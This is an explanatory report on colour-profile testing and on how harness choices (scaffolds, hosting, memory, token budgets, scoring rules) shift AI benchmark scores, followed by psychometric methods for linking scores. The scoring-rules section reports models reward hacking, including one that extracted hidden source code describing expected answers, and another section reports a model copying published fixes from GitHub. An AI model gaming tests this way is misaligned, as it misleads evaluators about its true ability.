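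According to the International Color Consortium, this imaginary print had no reference gamut (range of colours) until version 4.3 in 2010, and the gamut remains an optional target. ISO calls perceptual rendering "a proprietary art" and considers it undesirable to make every profile match the gamut exactly, because clipping pictures to fit it would discard information. Profiles from different companies should now work together reasonably well, but they give different pictures. *A testing paradigm for quantifying ICC profilers* (2019) still treated the profile-making software's own decisions as part of any rendering intent.

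### Colours that match under only one light

A colour can fit both gamuts and still lose information, because the PCS keeps only X, Y and Z. Suppose two printed patches reflect the shares R₁(λ) and R₂(λ) of the light at each wavelength λ, and have the same X, Y and Z under D50. For X, this means that

Σ S(λ) [R₁(λ) − R₂(λ)] x̄(λ) = 0

where S is the D50 light and x̄ is the standard observer's curve for X. The same must hold with ȳ and z̄, which makes three conditions. A spectrophotometer that takes a reading every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 records 31 numbers for each patch, so the patches can differ in many ways and still meet all three conditions. Under another lamp, S has different values, and the sums will usually no longer be zero. The patches that matched under D50 then have different colours. This effect is called *metamerism*.

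Colours made with different inks or dyes can match under one light and differ under another. A proof from an inkjet printer may match a magazine page in the print shop but look too green beside it in the customer's office. Chromatic adaptation cannot predict this, because it starts from the X, Y and Z values under the print shop's light, which are the same for the proof and the page.

An object's colour can depend heavily on the spectrum of the light. ISO gives the example of the gemstone alexandrite, which looks sea-green in daylight and purple under a tungsten lamp. The purple can't be predicted from the stone's X, Y and Z values in daylight. Measured colours can vary noticeably even between professional viewing booths, because the fluorescent lamps that imitate D50 come close to its overall tint but have spectra that differ from it and from one another.

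The consortium's more flexible format, iccMAX (or ICC.2), can avoid this problem. According to ISO, an iccMAX profile can specify a different light source or observer from the usual ones, or use a spectral connection space that carries the reflectance at each wavelength. Software that has the whole reflectance curve can redo the calculation with the office lamp's spectrum to predict whether the proof will still match. The format can also describe materials such as metallic paint, whose colour changes with the viewing angle.

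Someone has to measure the spectral data first, and an ordinary camera can't do this because it records only three numbers per pixel. The extra flexibility of iccMAX also makes profiles harder to process. The International Color Consortium's *Goals for profile assessment*, a checklist for profile makers, recommends estimating how much computation iccMAX profiles need, because they can contain calculations of unrestricted size. ISO does not expect any one system to support every iccMAX feature.

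### Testing a profile

Technicians express the error of a conversion as a colour difference, written ΔE. The simplest formula is the straight-line distance in CIELAB:

ΔE = √[(ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²]

P3's red and the clipped sRGB red differ by 1.9 in L\*, 13.7 in a\* and 29.0 in b\*, which gives a ΔE of 32. A newer formula, CIEDE2000, gives less weight to differences between vivid colours and yields only about 7 for the same pair. A ΔE therefore means little without the formula used to calculate it.

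A *round-trip test* converts a colour from the PCS to device values and back. With an sRGB profile, P3's red becomes (255, 0, 0) and returns as the duller sRGB red, an error of 32. A second trip starts from that duller red, which the screen can show, and returns it unchanged, so the first error came entirely from the gamut. With a printer profile, the second trip usually leaves a small error, because the tables for the two directions are not exact inverses.

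A profile can pass a round-trip test and still be wrong. If the technician measured the wrong paper, the conversions in both directions will contain the same mistake, and the round trip will cancel it out. Finding the mistake requires comparing the profile with new measurements, ideally of patches that weren't used to build it.

Patches from the original chart are a weaker test. ArgyllCMS's *profile/profcheck*, the manual for a free profile-checking program, points out that a lower ΔE on them does not always mean a better profile. Every reading includes some random variation from the printer and the instrument, which good software smooths out. A profile that reproduced all 1,617 patches of a standard chart perfectly would have copied the random variation in one printed sheet and its readings.

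The International Color Consortium recommends reporting the average error, the maximum and the 95th percentile, all in CIEDE2000. On a chart of that size, about 80 patches have errors above the 95th percentile, so a good average can hide many badly reproduced colours. Print shops often accept an average error of roughly 2 or 3 units on a proof, with the worst patches at around 5 or 6. A good profile of a stable screen may average about 1. There is no universal limit. BSI's *Image technology colour management evaluating colour transform accuracy in ICC profiles* describes the tolerances in ISO's guide to these tests as guidance that may not suit every application.

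The guide covers only the colorimetric intents. A perceptual conversion changes colours on purpose, so a large ΔE is not necessarily an error, and people have to judge the result by looking at pictures.

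## How much a score moves when only the harness changes

To profile a harness as technicians profile a printer, evaluators would need to know how much it affects scores. They can measure this by keeping the model and tasks fixed and changing one part of the harness at a time. The shifts found so far range from nothing measurable to several times the original score.

### Scaffolds

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs and other issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each one, and hidden tests check the repair. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. With 500 tasks, two runs of the same system rarely differ by more than about 6 points by chance, so most of a difference that large is probably real. Comparing the best and worst of several scaffolds exaggerates it a little.

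Older models' scores moved by similar amounts. Brand and Denain (2025) reported in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that GPT-4o scored 23% in one scaffold and 33.2% in another, and that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. In Brand and Denain's own runs, some models often failed tasks because they didn't call the scaffold's tools correctly, whether or not they could have fixed the bug.

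OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls SWE-bench Verified, the source of these figures, increasingly contaminated and recommends a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on SWE-bench Pro also vary with the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code.

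On other tasks, the same model gained nothing from Claude Code. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. With GPT-5, METR also compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. One possible reason is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help.

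*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for three newer open models on all 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have that time limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

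| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

Each score has a standard error of 0.6 to 1.4 points. GLM-5.3's differences could easily be chance, and Kimi K3's are barely large enough to detect, but Inkling clearly did worse in Pi. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so there was little room for their scores to differ.

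The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. Under a tight token limit, that difference could affect scores.

### Serving

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host it and sell access. Epoch AI ran five open models on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. All five models' scores varied by host. The choice of host hurt the score of GLM-4.6, then a new model, more than that of the established Qwen3.

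Many causes of the score differences were faults in the service. Some hosts rejected requests when they were busy, returned empty or incomplete answers, or cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. In one case an intermediary failed to pass the reasoning-effort setting to Amazon's service, and gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, so a busy host could make a model look less knowledgeable. It normally clears such errors before publishing scores on its public benchmarking hub.

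A gap of a few points between two hosts may still be due to chance. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss-120B, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

Hosts without faults can also produce different scores, because they use different software to run the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that the choice of software often shifts accuracy by several points. This reordered the models in only one of 20 combinations of software and benchmark, but most of the models were far apart in accuracy to begin with.

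### Computing resources

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it used more than the benchmark's recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

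Raising resources to three times the recommended amount cut crashes of the test machine from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed (p = 0.40), because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. With still more resources, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so the model must have solved tasks that it could not solve with less memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large software packages and run out of memory before they write any code, while others do the mathematics with Python's built-in tools and need far less memory.

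The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks use less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each and found that increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points.

Internet access can matter more than memory. While preparing their repaired benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published fixes from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 of the original 731 tasks. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are worth about 16 points, although the model might have failed a few of them on a second attempt even with GitHub available.

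### Token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on these ranges by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

The score at that budget is therefore a lower bound on what the models can do. If two developers stop at different budgets, part of the gap between their scores comes from the difference in budget.

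That part can be estimated when the curve has a regular shape. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. In its example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens would report about 17.5% for the same model.

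In the tests, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The samples were large enough to show that success rates rise with the budget, but too small to measure the rates precisely. A run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so the expense comes from repeating many tasks many times.

Larger token budgets also raise scores on some benchmarks outside cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

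AISI also estimated *time horizons*, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. At 80% reliability, the leading models' horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with a token budget of 2.5 million to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget also made progress look slower.

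Other tests found smaller gains or none. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but each tenfold increase in tokens eventually brought smaller gains. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that longer runs stopped helping after a point. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, its time horizon barely changed. A correction for budget that works on one benchmark could therefore be badly wrong on another.

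### Scoring rules

METR normally reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model attempts every task six times, and METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. People also review suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, which means getting credit by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

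OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR disallowed the successes that came from reward hacking. Both figures come from the same runs, so the drop was not caused by random variation in the model's attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an even harder case. It cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

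| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement, partly because its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Leaving the attempts out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR suspects that scaffold prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. If so, the effect of the scoring rule would depend on the rest of the harness.

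Scoring code can also contain bugs. In the original SWE-bench Pro, 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed because the grading program could not install its tests over a file that the model had edited. After Dan and colleagues repaired the program, no run failed for this reason.

### Gaps between models

Recent models are often only a few points apart. On Vals AI's archived SWE-bench leaderboard, the models ranked 21st to 31st, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, scored between 78.2% and 82.0%. The top four systems on SWE-Bench Pro V2 ranged from 96.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 99.4% for Claude Opus 5. Research papers typically present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

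The larger scaffold effects, at 7.5 to 15 points, and the effect of internet access are therefore bigger than the gaps readers usually care about. Memory limits and serving software shift scores by about as much as those gaps. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic tests until they know the set-ups match. AISI had estimated from fixed-budget tests that the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months. If METR's software tasks followed a similar trend, the correction to GPT-5.4's score would equal about five months of progress.

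Across a whole leaderboard, the model still matters much more than the scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. Most models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes the two effects hard to separate, so the best evidence comes from 35 runs in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. These shares are rough, and the scaffold's could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the data are better, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

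*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also supports this. It estimates how much each model and each harness raises or lowers a score, and the estimates span 45 points for models and about 9 for harnesses.

The scaffold's share looks small partly because leaderboards include weak and outdated models that score far below the best. Nine points is only a fifth of 45, but it is more than twice the gap between the 21st and 31st models on Vals AI's list. Someone choosing between this month's leading models needs to account for the scaffold, which usually matters little when comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one.

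### Chance and lasting shifts

Small experiments can make chance look like a harness effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on the same 15 customer-service tasks, once each. GPT-4o's score changed by up to 26.7 points between scaffolds, a difference of four tasks. Chance could account for about 13 points, or two tasks. More runs would show how much of the change came from the scaffold, but they would not remove that part. If a scaffold lowers a model's score by 5 points on average, it will still do so however often the evaluator repeats the test.

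A scaffold can also shift the average score while explaining very little of the variance in results. In the experiment with three open models, Dan and colleagues attributed only 0.3% of the variance to the scaffold, compared with 32% to the task and 2.7% to the model. Most of the rest was unpredictable variation between runs. These shares describe single attempts, which either pass or fail. Averaging over 642 tasks cancels most of the variation between runs but leaves the scaffold's effect. Averaged over the three models, the scores were 92.2% in Pi, 94.3% in mini-swe-agent and 95.2% in OpenCode, a range of 3 points.

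If the aim is to estimate a model's average score across scaffolds of this kind, the two sources of error combine roughly as

total error = √(c²/n + s²/m)

Here c is the error from chance in one run of the benchmark, n is the number of runs, s is the typical difference between one scaffold's score and the average across scaffolds, and m is the number of scaffolds. In this experiment c was around 1 point and s around 1.5. One run in one scaffold has an error of √(1 + 2.25) = 1.8 points. Ten runs in that scaffold reduce the error only to 1.5. Dividing the tasks of a single run among three scaffolds reduces it to 1.3, with a tenth as many attempts as the ten runs.

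*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit on larger leaderboards. It estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistent each benchmark's ranking of models would be with other tasks and scaffolds. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised this reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks analysed. For Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test with 300 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

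Some harness effects also change over time. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it has not measured the effect. Spreading the runs over several days would average this out, but doing ten in one afternoon would not. Upgrades cause longer-lasting changes. When Epoch AI improved its scaffold, computing environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. The default graph on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

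## How testing statistics puts different tests on one scale

More runs can average out chance, but only a conversion can correct a lasting shift between two harnesses. Testing organisations have worked on such conversions for about a century. During the First World War, the US Army used several forms of an intelligence test, the Army Alpha, to prevent cheating. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), the test's makers assigned questions to the forms at random, checked how hard each form was, and treated raw scores as interchangeable across the forms that passed this check. Later test makers also began to adjust scores. The SAT, a US university admissions test, had two editions in 1938, and in 1941 its makers used shared questions to convert scores between editions.

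Statisticians call the conversion of scores from one test to the scale of another *linking*.

### Equating, concordance and prediction

The strongest kind of linking is *equating*, which corrects for small differences in difficulty between forms of a test that were built to the same specification. Equated scores are interchangeable, so a university does not need to know which form an applicant took.

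A *concordance* links different tests that have similar uses, such as the SAT and the ACT, through a table of comparable scores. The table strictly applies only to the group of people whose scores were used to make it. *Prediction* requires even less similarity between tests. It estimates a person's probable score on one test from their score on another, and it needs data from people who took both.

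Equating and concordance can use the same simple formula, which matches the averages (μ) and standard deviations (σ) of the two tests:

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Prediction multiplies the slope by the correlation between the tests, ρ:

y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Suppose test X has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, test Y has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is 0.8. Someone who scores 75 on X is 1.5 standard deviations above average. The matching formula gives 80 on Y, which is also 1.5 standard deviations above average. The prediction formula gives 74, because people with very high scores on one test tend to be closer to average on another.

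The two formulas also give different results in reverse. Matching turns the 80 back into 75, but predicting X from a Y score of 74 gives 69.6. Prediction therefore cannot define a shared scale, because a score would change each time someone converted it to that scale and back.

When the relationship between two tests is curved, statisticians can match percentiles instead. The score that 90% of people fall below on one test then corresponds to the score that 90% fall below on the other.

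Either kind of matching always produces an answer, even for unrelated tests. Moses describes a rule from the psychometrician Neil Dorans, who argues against producing a concordance unless the correlation between the two tests' scores is at least 0.866. At that level, knowing someone's score on one test halves the uncertainty about their score on the other, since 1 − √(1 − 0.866²) = 0.5. The correlation of 0.8 in the example would reduce it by only 40%.

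Even a good concordance can be wrong for part of the population. In one published concordance, mathematics made up a quarter of the ACT total and half of the SAT total, and the right conversion differed between men and women and between ethnic groups. Converting between two benchmark averages could cause the same problem for developers whose models are unusually good at coding, if one average includes more coding tasks than the other.

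### Requirements for interchangeable scores

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, set out five requirements for equating:

- Both tests measure the same construct, meaning the same ability or skill.
- Both tests are equally reliable, so chance affects their scores to the same degree.
- The conversion is symmetric, so converting from X to Y and back returns the original score.
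- The tests are equitable, so no test-taker has a reason to prefer one of them.
- The conversion is population invariant, so it comes out the same whichever group supplied the data.

Four of the five requirements appear in a list that other researchers credit to a 1980 book by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. The fifth is equal reliability, which the commentary *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* considers more of a convenience than a requirement. But unequal reliability can undermine equity. Luck plays a larger part in the less reliable test, so a candidate slightly below the pass mark has a better chance of passing it, while a candidate slightly above the mark is safer taking the more reliable one.

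Moses adds that both tests must take place under the same conditions, including instructions, layout, timing, aids and scoring procedures. A harness specifies much the same things, so by this standard evaluators cannot equate scores from two different harnesses, even if the tasks are identical. They may still be able to link the scores in one of the weaker senses.

Schools faced a milder version of this problem when tests moved from paper to computers. Reviews found that the two versions gave comparable scores more often than not. But in special studies for large national and international assessments, nine- to fourteen-year-olds found questions harder on a screen. Because the questions were the same, test makers could only detect the difference in difficulty by testing pupils both on paper and on screen.

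Population invariance is the easiest requirement to check with data. Dorans and Holland proposed working out the conversion separately for each group and measuring how far the results differ from the conversion for the whole population. The 2023 MMLU scores allow a rough version of this check. A line through the smallest and largest LLaMA models converts a score of 50% in Berkeley's code to 41.8% in EleutherAI's. A line through the two Falcon models converts the same score to 49.3%. Two models are too few to establish a line for Falcon, but the conversion appears to depend on the model family.

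In practice, no two tests meet all the requirements perfectly. Testing programmes therefore check whether a discrepancy would change the scores they report, and often ignore discrepancies smaller than half a reporting unit.

Some tests are too different to link. In 1997 the US Congress asked whether one scale could relate all the commercial and state school tests to each other and to the national assessment. The National Research Council's *Equivalency and Linkage of Educational Tests* (1998) concluded that a single scale for all the commercial and state tests was not feasible. A reference task set would avoid part of that difficulty, because every developer would run the same tasks. But testing conditions would vary more between developers than they do between schools.

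### Common test-takers and common tasks

Linking two tests requires separating the difficulty of the tests from the ability of the people who took them. An average of 70% on one test and 60% on another could mean the first test was easier or the people who took it were better. Analysts can tell these explanations apart with an *anchor*, which is something that appears in both tests.

The anchor can be a group of test-takers. If the same people take both tests, any difference in their average score reflects the tests. Human test-takers get tired, and they may learn something from the first test that helps them on the second, so test makers often give half the group the tests in the opposite order. Language models are easier to use as anchors because each test can start in a new session with no memory of the last one. Hugging Face's eight models were an anchor of this kind.

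The anchor can also be a set of shared tasks. Suppose one group averages 70% on test X, another averages 60% on test Y, and both groups answer the same 20 extra questions. If the first group averages 65% on those and the second averages 55%, the difference in ability accounts for about all of the difference between the test averages, so the two tests are about equally hard.

Moses recommends an anchor of at least 20 questions or 20% of the test, with a mix of content and average difficulty similar to the test's. Test makers should put the shared questions in similar positions in both tests and check for any that give odd results. If the anchor is a separate section that doesn't count towards the score, they should also disguise it, because people who recognise it may not try as hard, which would make the conversion wrong for everyone.

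### Item response theory

Averages depend on which tasks a test happens to contain. *Item response theory* (IRT) instead estimates each test-taker's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, b, on one scale. Its simplest form is the one-parameter or Rasch model, in which, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty:

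P = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ − b))]

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 12% if it is two units below.

The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination*, a, for each task:

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−a(θ − b))]

Discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time when a = 2, compared with 73% when a = 1. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success, which is useful for multiple-choice questions that a weak model can guess.

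The choice of formula affects what counts as ability. In the one-parameter model, two language models that solve equally many of the same tasks get the same ability. In the two-parameter model, a solved task with a = 2 counts four times as much as one with a = 0.5. *Position* (2025) objects that IRT therefore assumes a different theory of capability than ordinary accuracy does, and that evaluators who don't say which they are using will mislead readers. In practice the difference can be small. When Bulut fitted both models to the coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, the two sets of ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995.

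### Joining two scales

IRT scales have no natural zero or unit. If an evaluator adds 5 to every ability and difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so does every predicted chance of success. The predictions also stay the same if the evaluator doubles every ability and difficulty and halves every discrimination. Software usually fixes the scale by setting the test-takers' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 0 represents a higher level of ability when the test-takers are stronger.

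If the two-parameter model fits both tests, a straight line converts one scale to the other:

θ\* = Aθ + B

Difficulties convert in the same way, b\* = Ab + B, and discriminations become a\* = a/A. The *mean/sigma* method finds A and B from the difficulties of the shared tasks:

A = SD(b\*) / SD(b)

B = mean(b\*) − A × mean(b)

Suppose three shared tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the first test's scale and −0.7, 0.5 and 1.7 on the second's. Their standard deviations are 0.816 and 0.980, so A = 0.980 / 0.816 = 1.2. Their averages are 0 and 0.5, so B = 0.5 − 1.2 × 0 = 0.5.

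A model with an ability of 0.8 on the first scale then has an ability of 1.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.46 on the second. The conversion should leave its chance of success on any task unchanged. For a task with difficulty b = 0.3 and discrimination a = 1.5, the first scale gives a(θ − b) = 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. On the second scale, the difficulty is 0.86 and the discrimination is 1.25, which gives 1.25 × 0.60 = 0.75, so the chance of success is 68% on both scales.

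The three tasks in this example agree perfectly, but real tasks do not. Suppose the answer to the hardest task had leaked before the second test, so that its difficulty there came out as 1.1 instead of 1.7. A would fall to 0.92 and B to 0.3, and the model's converted ability would be 1.03 instead of 1.46. One faulty task out of three can change the result this much, which is one reason for using at least 20.

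With common test-takers, evaluators can apply the same formulas to the abilities of the shared models instead of the difficulties of the shared tasks.

### Applying IRT to language models

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used common test-takers on a large scale, with answers from more than 3,000 models to five benchmarks. Fitting the three-parameter model to all the tasks at once would have taken too much computation, so they divided the tasks into sets of at least 100, fitted each set separately, and joined the resulting scales by the mean/sigma method. Every model had answered every task, so all the models could serve as anchors.

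The model fit the answers acceptably or well on all five benchmarks, and it let Li and colleagues choose the most informative tasks for each language model. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, 41 of the 5,600 tasks were enough to estimate ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale where most models fall between −3 and 3. The task difficulties also worked reasonably well for model families and newer models left out of the fitting. Because all the answers came from Hugging Face's leaderboard, the study is evidence that IRT can put scores from different sets of tasks on one scale, but not that it can do the same for scores from different harnesses.

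*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) came closer to linking harnesses. It combined MMLU results from Hugging Face's leaderboard, which recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, with results from Stanford's HELM, which recorded whether the model's answer was right. The method linked the two sets of results by giving each model that was on both leaderboards a single ability estimate.

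This works only if a model has the same expected success on a question in both set-ups. Takayama and Shimizu warn that this may not be true, and they found systematic shifts in ability between the set-ups. A model's position on the joint scale therefore depended partly on which leaderboard tested it.

### Too few models, and models that are too alike

AI benchmarks often test a few dozen models on thousands of questions, whereas a school test may have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions. The number of models limits how precisely evaluators can estimate each question's difficulty. In the one-parameter model, the standard error of a question's difficulty is at least 2/√n for n models, which is 0.37 with 30 models and 0.04 with 3,000. An error of 0.37 in a single question's difficulty is large compared with the differences in the worked example above.

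In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with simulated data, for which they knew the true abilities and difficulties. They based the simulations on six widely used benchmarks and tested three IRT models and four estimation methods under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could not handle some of the largest benchmarks. Faster methods could, but they gave unreliable difficulty estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Real abilities often cluster, for example when many developers release models of about the same strength.

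Bulut followed the advice of Jiang and colleagues to test a fitted model on simulated data, and got a more encouraging result. On simulated leaderboards with as few as 27 runs, the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But this was an easier test, because the simulations drew abilities from a bell-shaped distribution and gave every task the same discrimination, as the fitted model assumes.

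Results from real data can be much less stable. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) used IRT to judge which tasks resemble one another, with only 18 models at a time. The correlation between results from different sets of models ranged from 0.92 on one benchmark down to 0.30 on another.

Many models are also close relatives, because people make new ones by further training an existing one. Relatives tend to fail on the same tasks, so each adds less information than an unrelated model would. Takayama and Shimizu point out that this breaks the assumption behind their standard errors. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the size of the problem. If n models belong to families of m, and the answers within a family have a correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

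n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

unrelated models. With r = 0.5, 30 models in three families of ten are worth between five and six unrelated ones. Under the same assumptions, 3,000 models in families of ten are still worth about 545. Running one model many times does not help, because it measures that model more precisely without adding a test-taker.

### Tasks that favour one family of models

A test question shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Test makers routinely look for such questions, and evaluators can do the same, with families of models as the groups.

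Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, examined five benchmarks and the model families Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They split the models into two halves, keeping all models from the same organisation or person together. They used one half to find the tasks on which the families differed least after allowing for ability. They then scored the other half on only those tasks, keeping the original balance of subjects and difficulty. For comparison, they scored the models on 1,000 random task selections of the same size and balance.

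The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. Pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped much more often:

| Benchmark | Close pairs that swapped on family-neutral tasks | Close pairs that swapped on random tasks (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
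| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the choice of tasks therefore decided many close comparisons between families. No family benefited consistently across the benchmarks. A task that favours one family may still be fair, because that family may be better at something the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Shared tasks that favour one family of models make poor anchors. If they favoured Llama models, for example, the conversion would overstate or understate every other Llama score as well. Evaluators can try to avoid this by choosing tasks whose relative difficulty stays consistent. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) did this for translated benchmarks. Its anchors were the quarter of tasks whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. It used them to put each language on the English scale before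 looking for tasks that translation had made harder or easier.

That selection cannot detect a change that affects every task equally. If a translation made all the questions harder by the same amount, their difficulty ranking would stay the same, and the change would appear in the converted scores as a loss of ability. A harness that made every task equally harder would also go undetected.

### Linking METR's two time-horizon scales

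Developers and evaluators also need links when a benchmark changes. METR has published time horizons from two versions of its test, 1.0 and 1.1, and seven models have results from both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used them as common test-takers and fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon)

On this scale, one unit is a doubling of the horizon. If β were 1, the new version would multiply every model's horizon by the same factor, and the pace of progress would look the same in both versions. Costa estimated β as 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one of the seven models gave estimates between 1.126 and 1.275.

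A slope of 1.206 makes a clear difference over a long trend. Two models that are four doublings apart in version 1.0, a factor of 16, would be 4.8 doublings apart in version 1.1, a factor of 28. The confidence interval for the second factor is 17 to 47. If horizons doubled every six months on the old scale, they would double about every five months on the new one for the same models. Anyone who combined old and new results in one graph without converting them could mistake part of the change of scale for faster progress.

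Costa also linked MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models. The slope was 1.312 for raw percentages, 1.984 for their logarithms and 0.976 for their log-odds. Whether the newer test spreads models further apart therefore depends on how the analyst expresses the scores. Log-odds are a natural choice for percentages, which cannot go below 0 or above 100, but other choices are also reasonable. The two tests also differ in their questions and the reasoning they require, so Costa treats this link as a stress test and not as equating.

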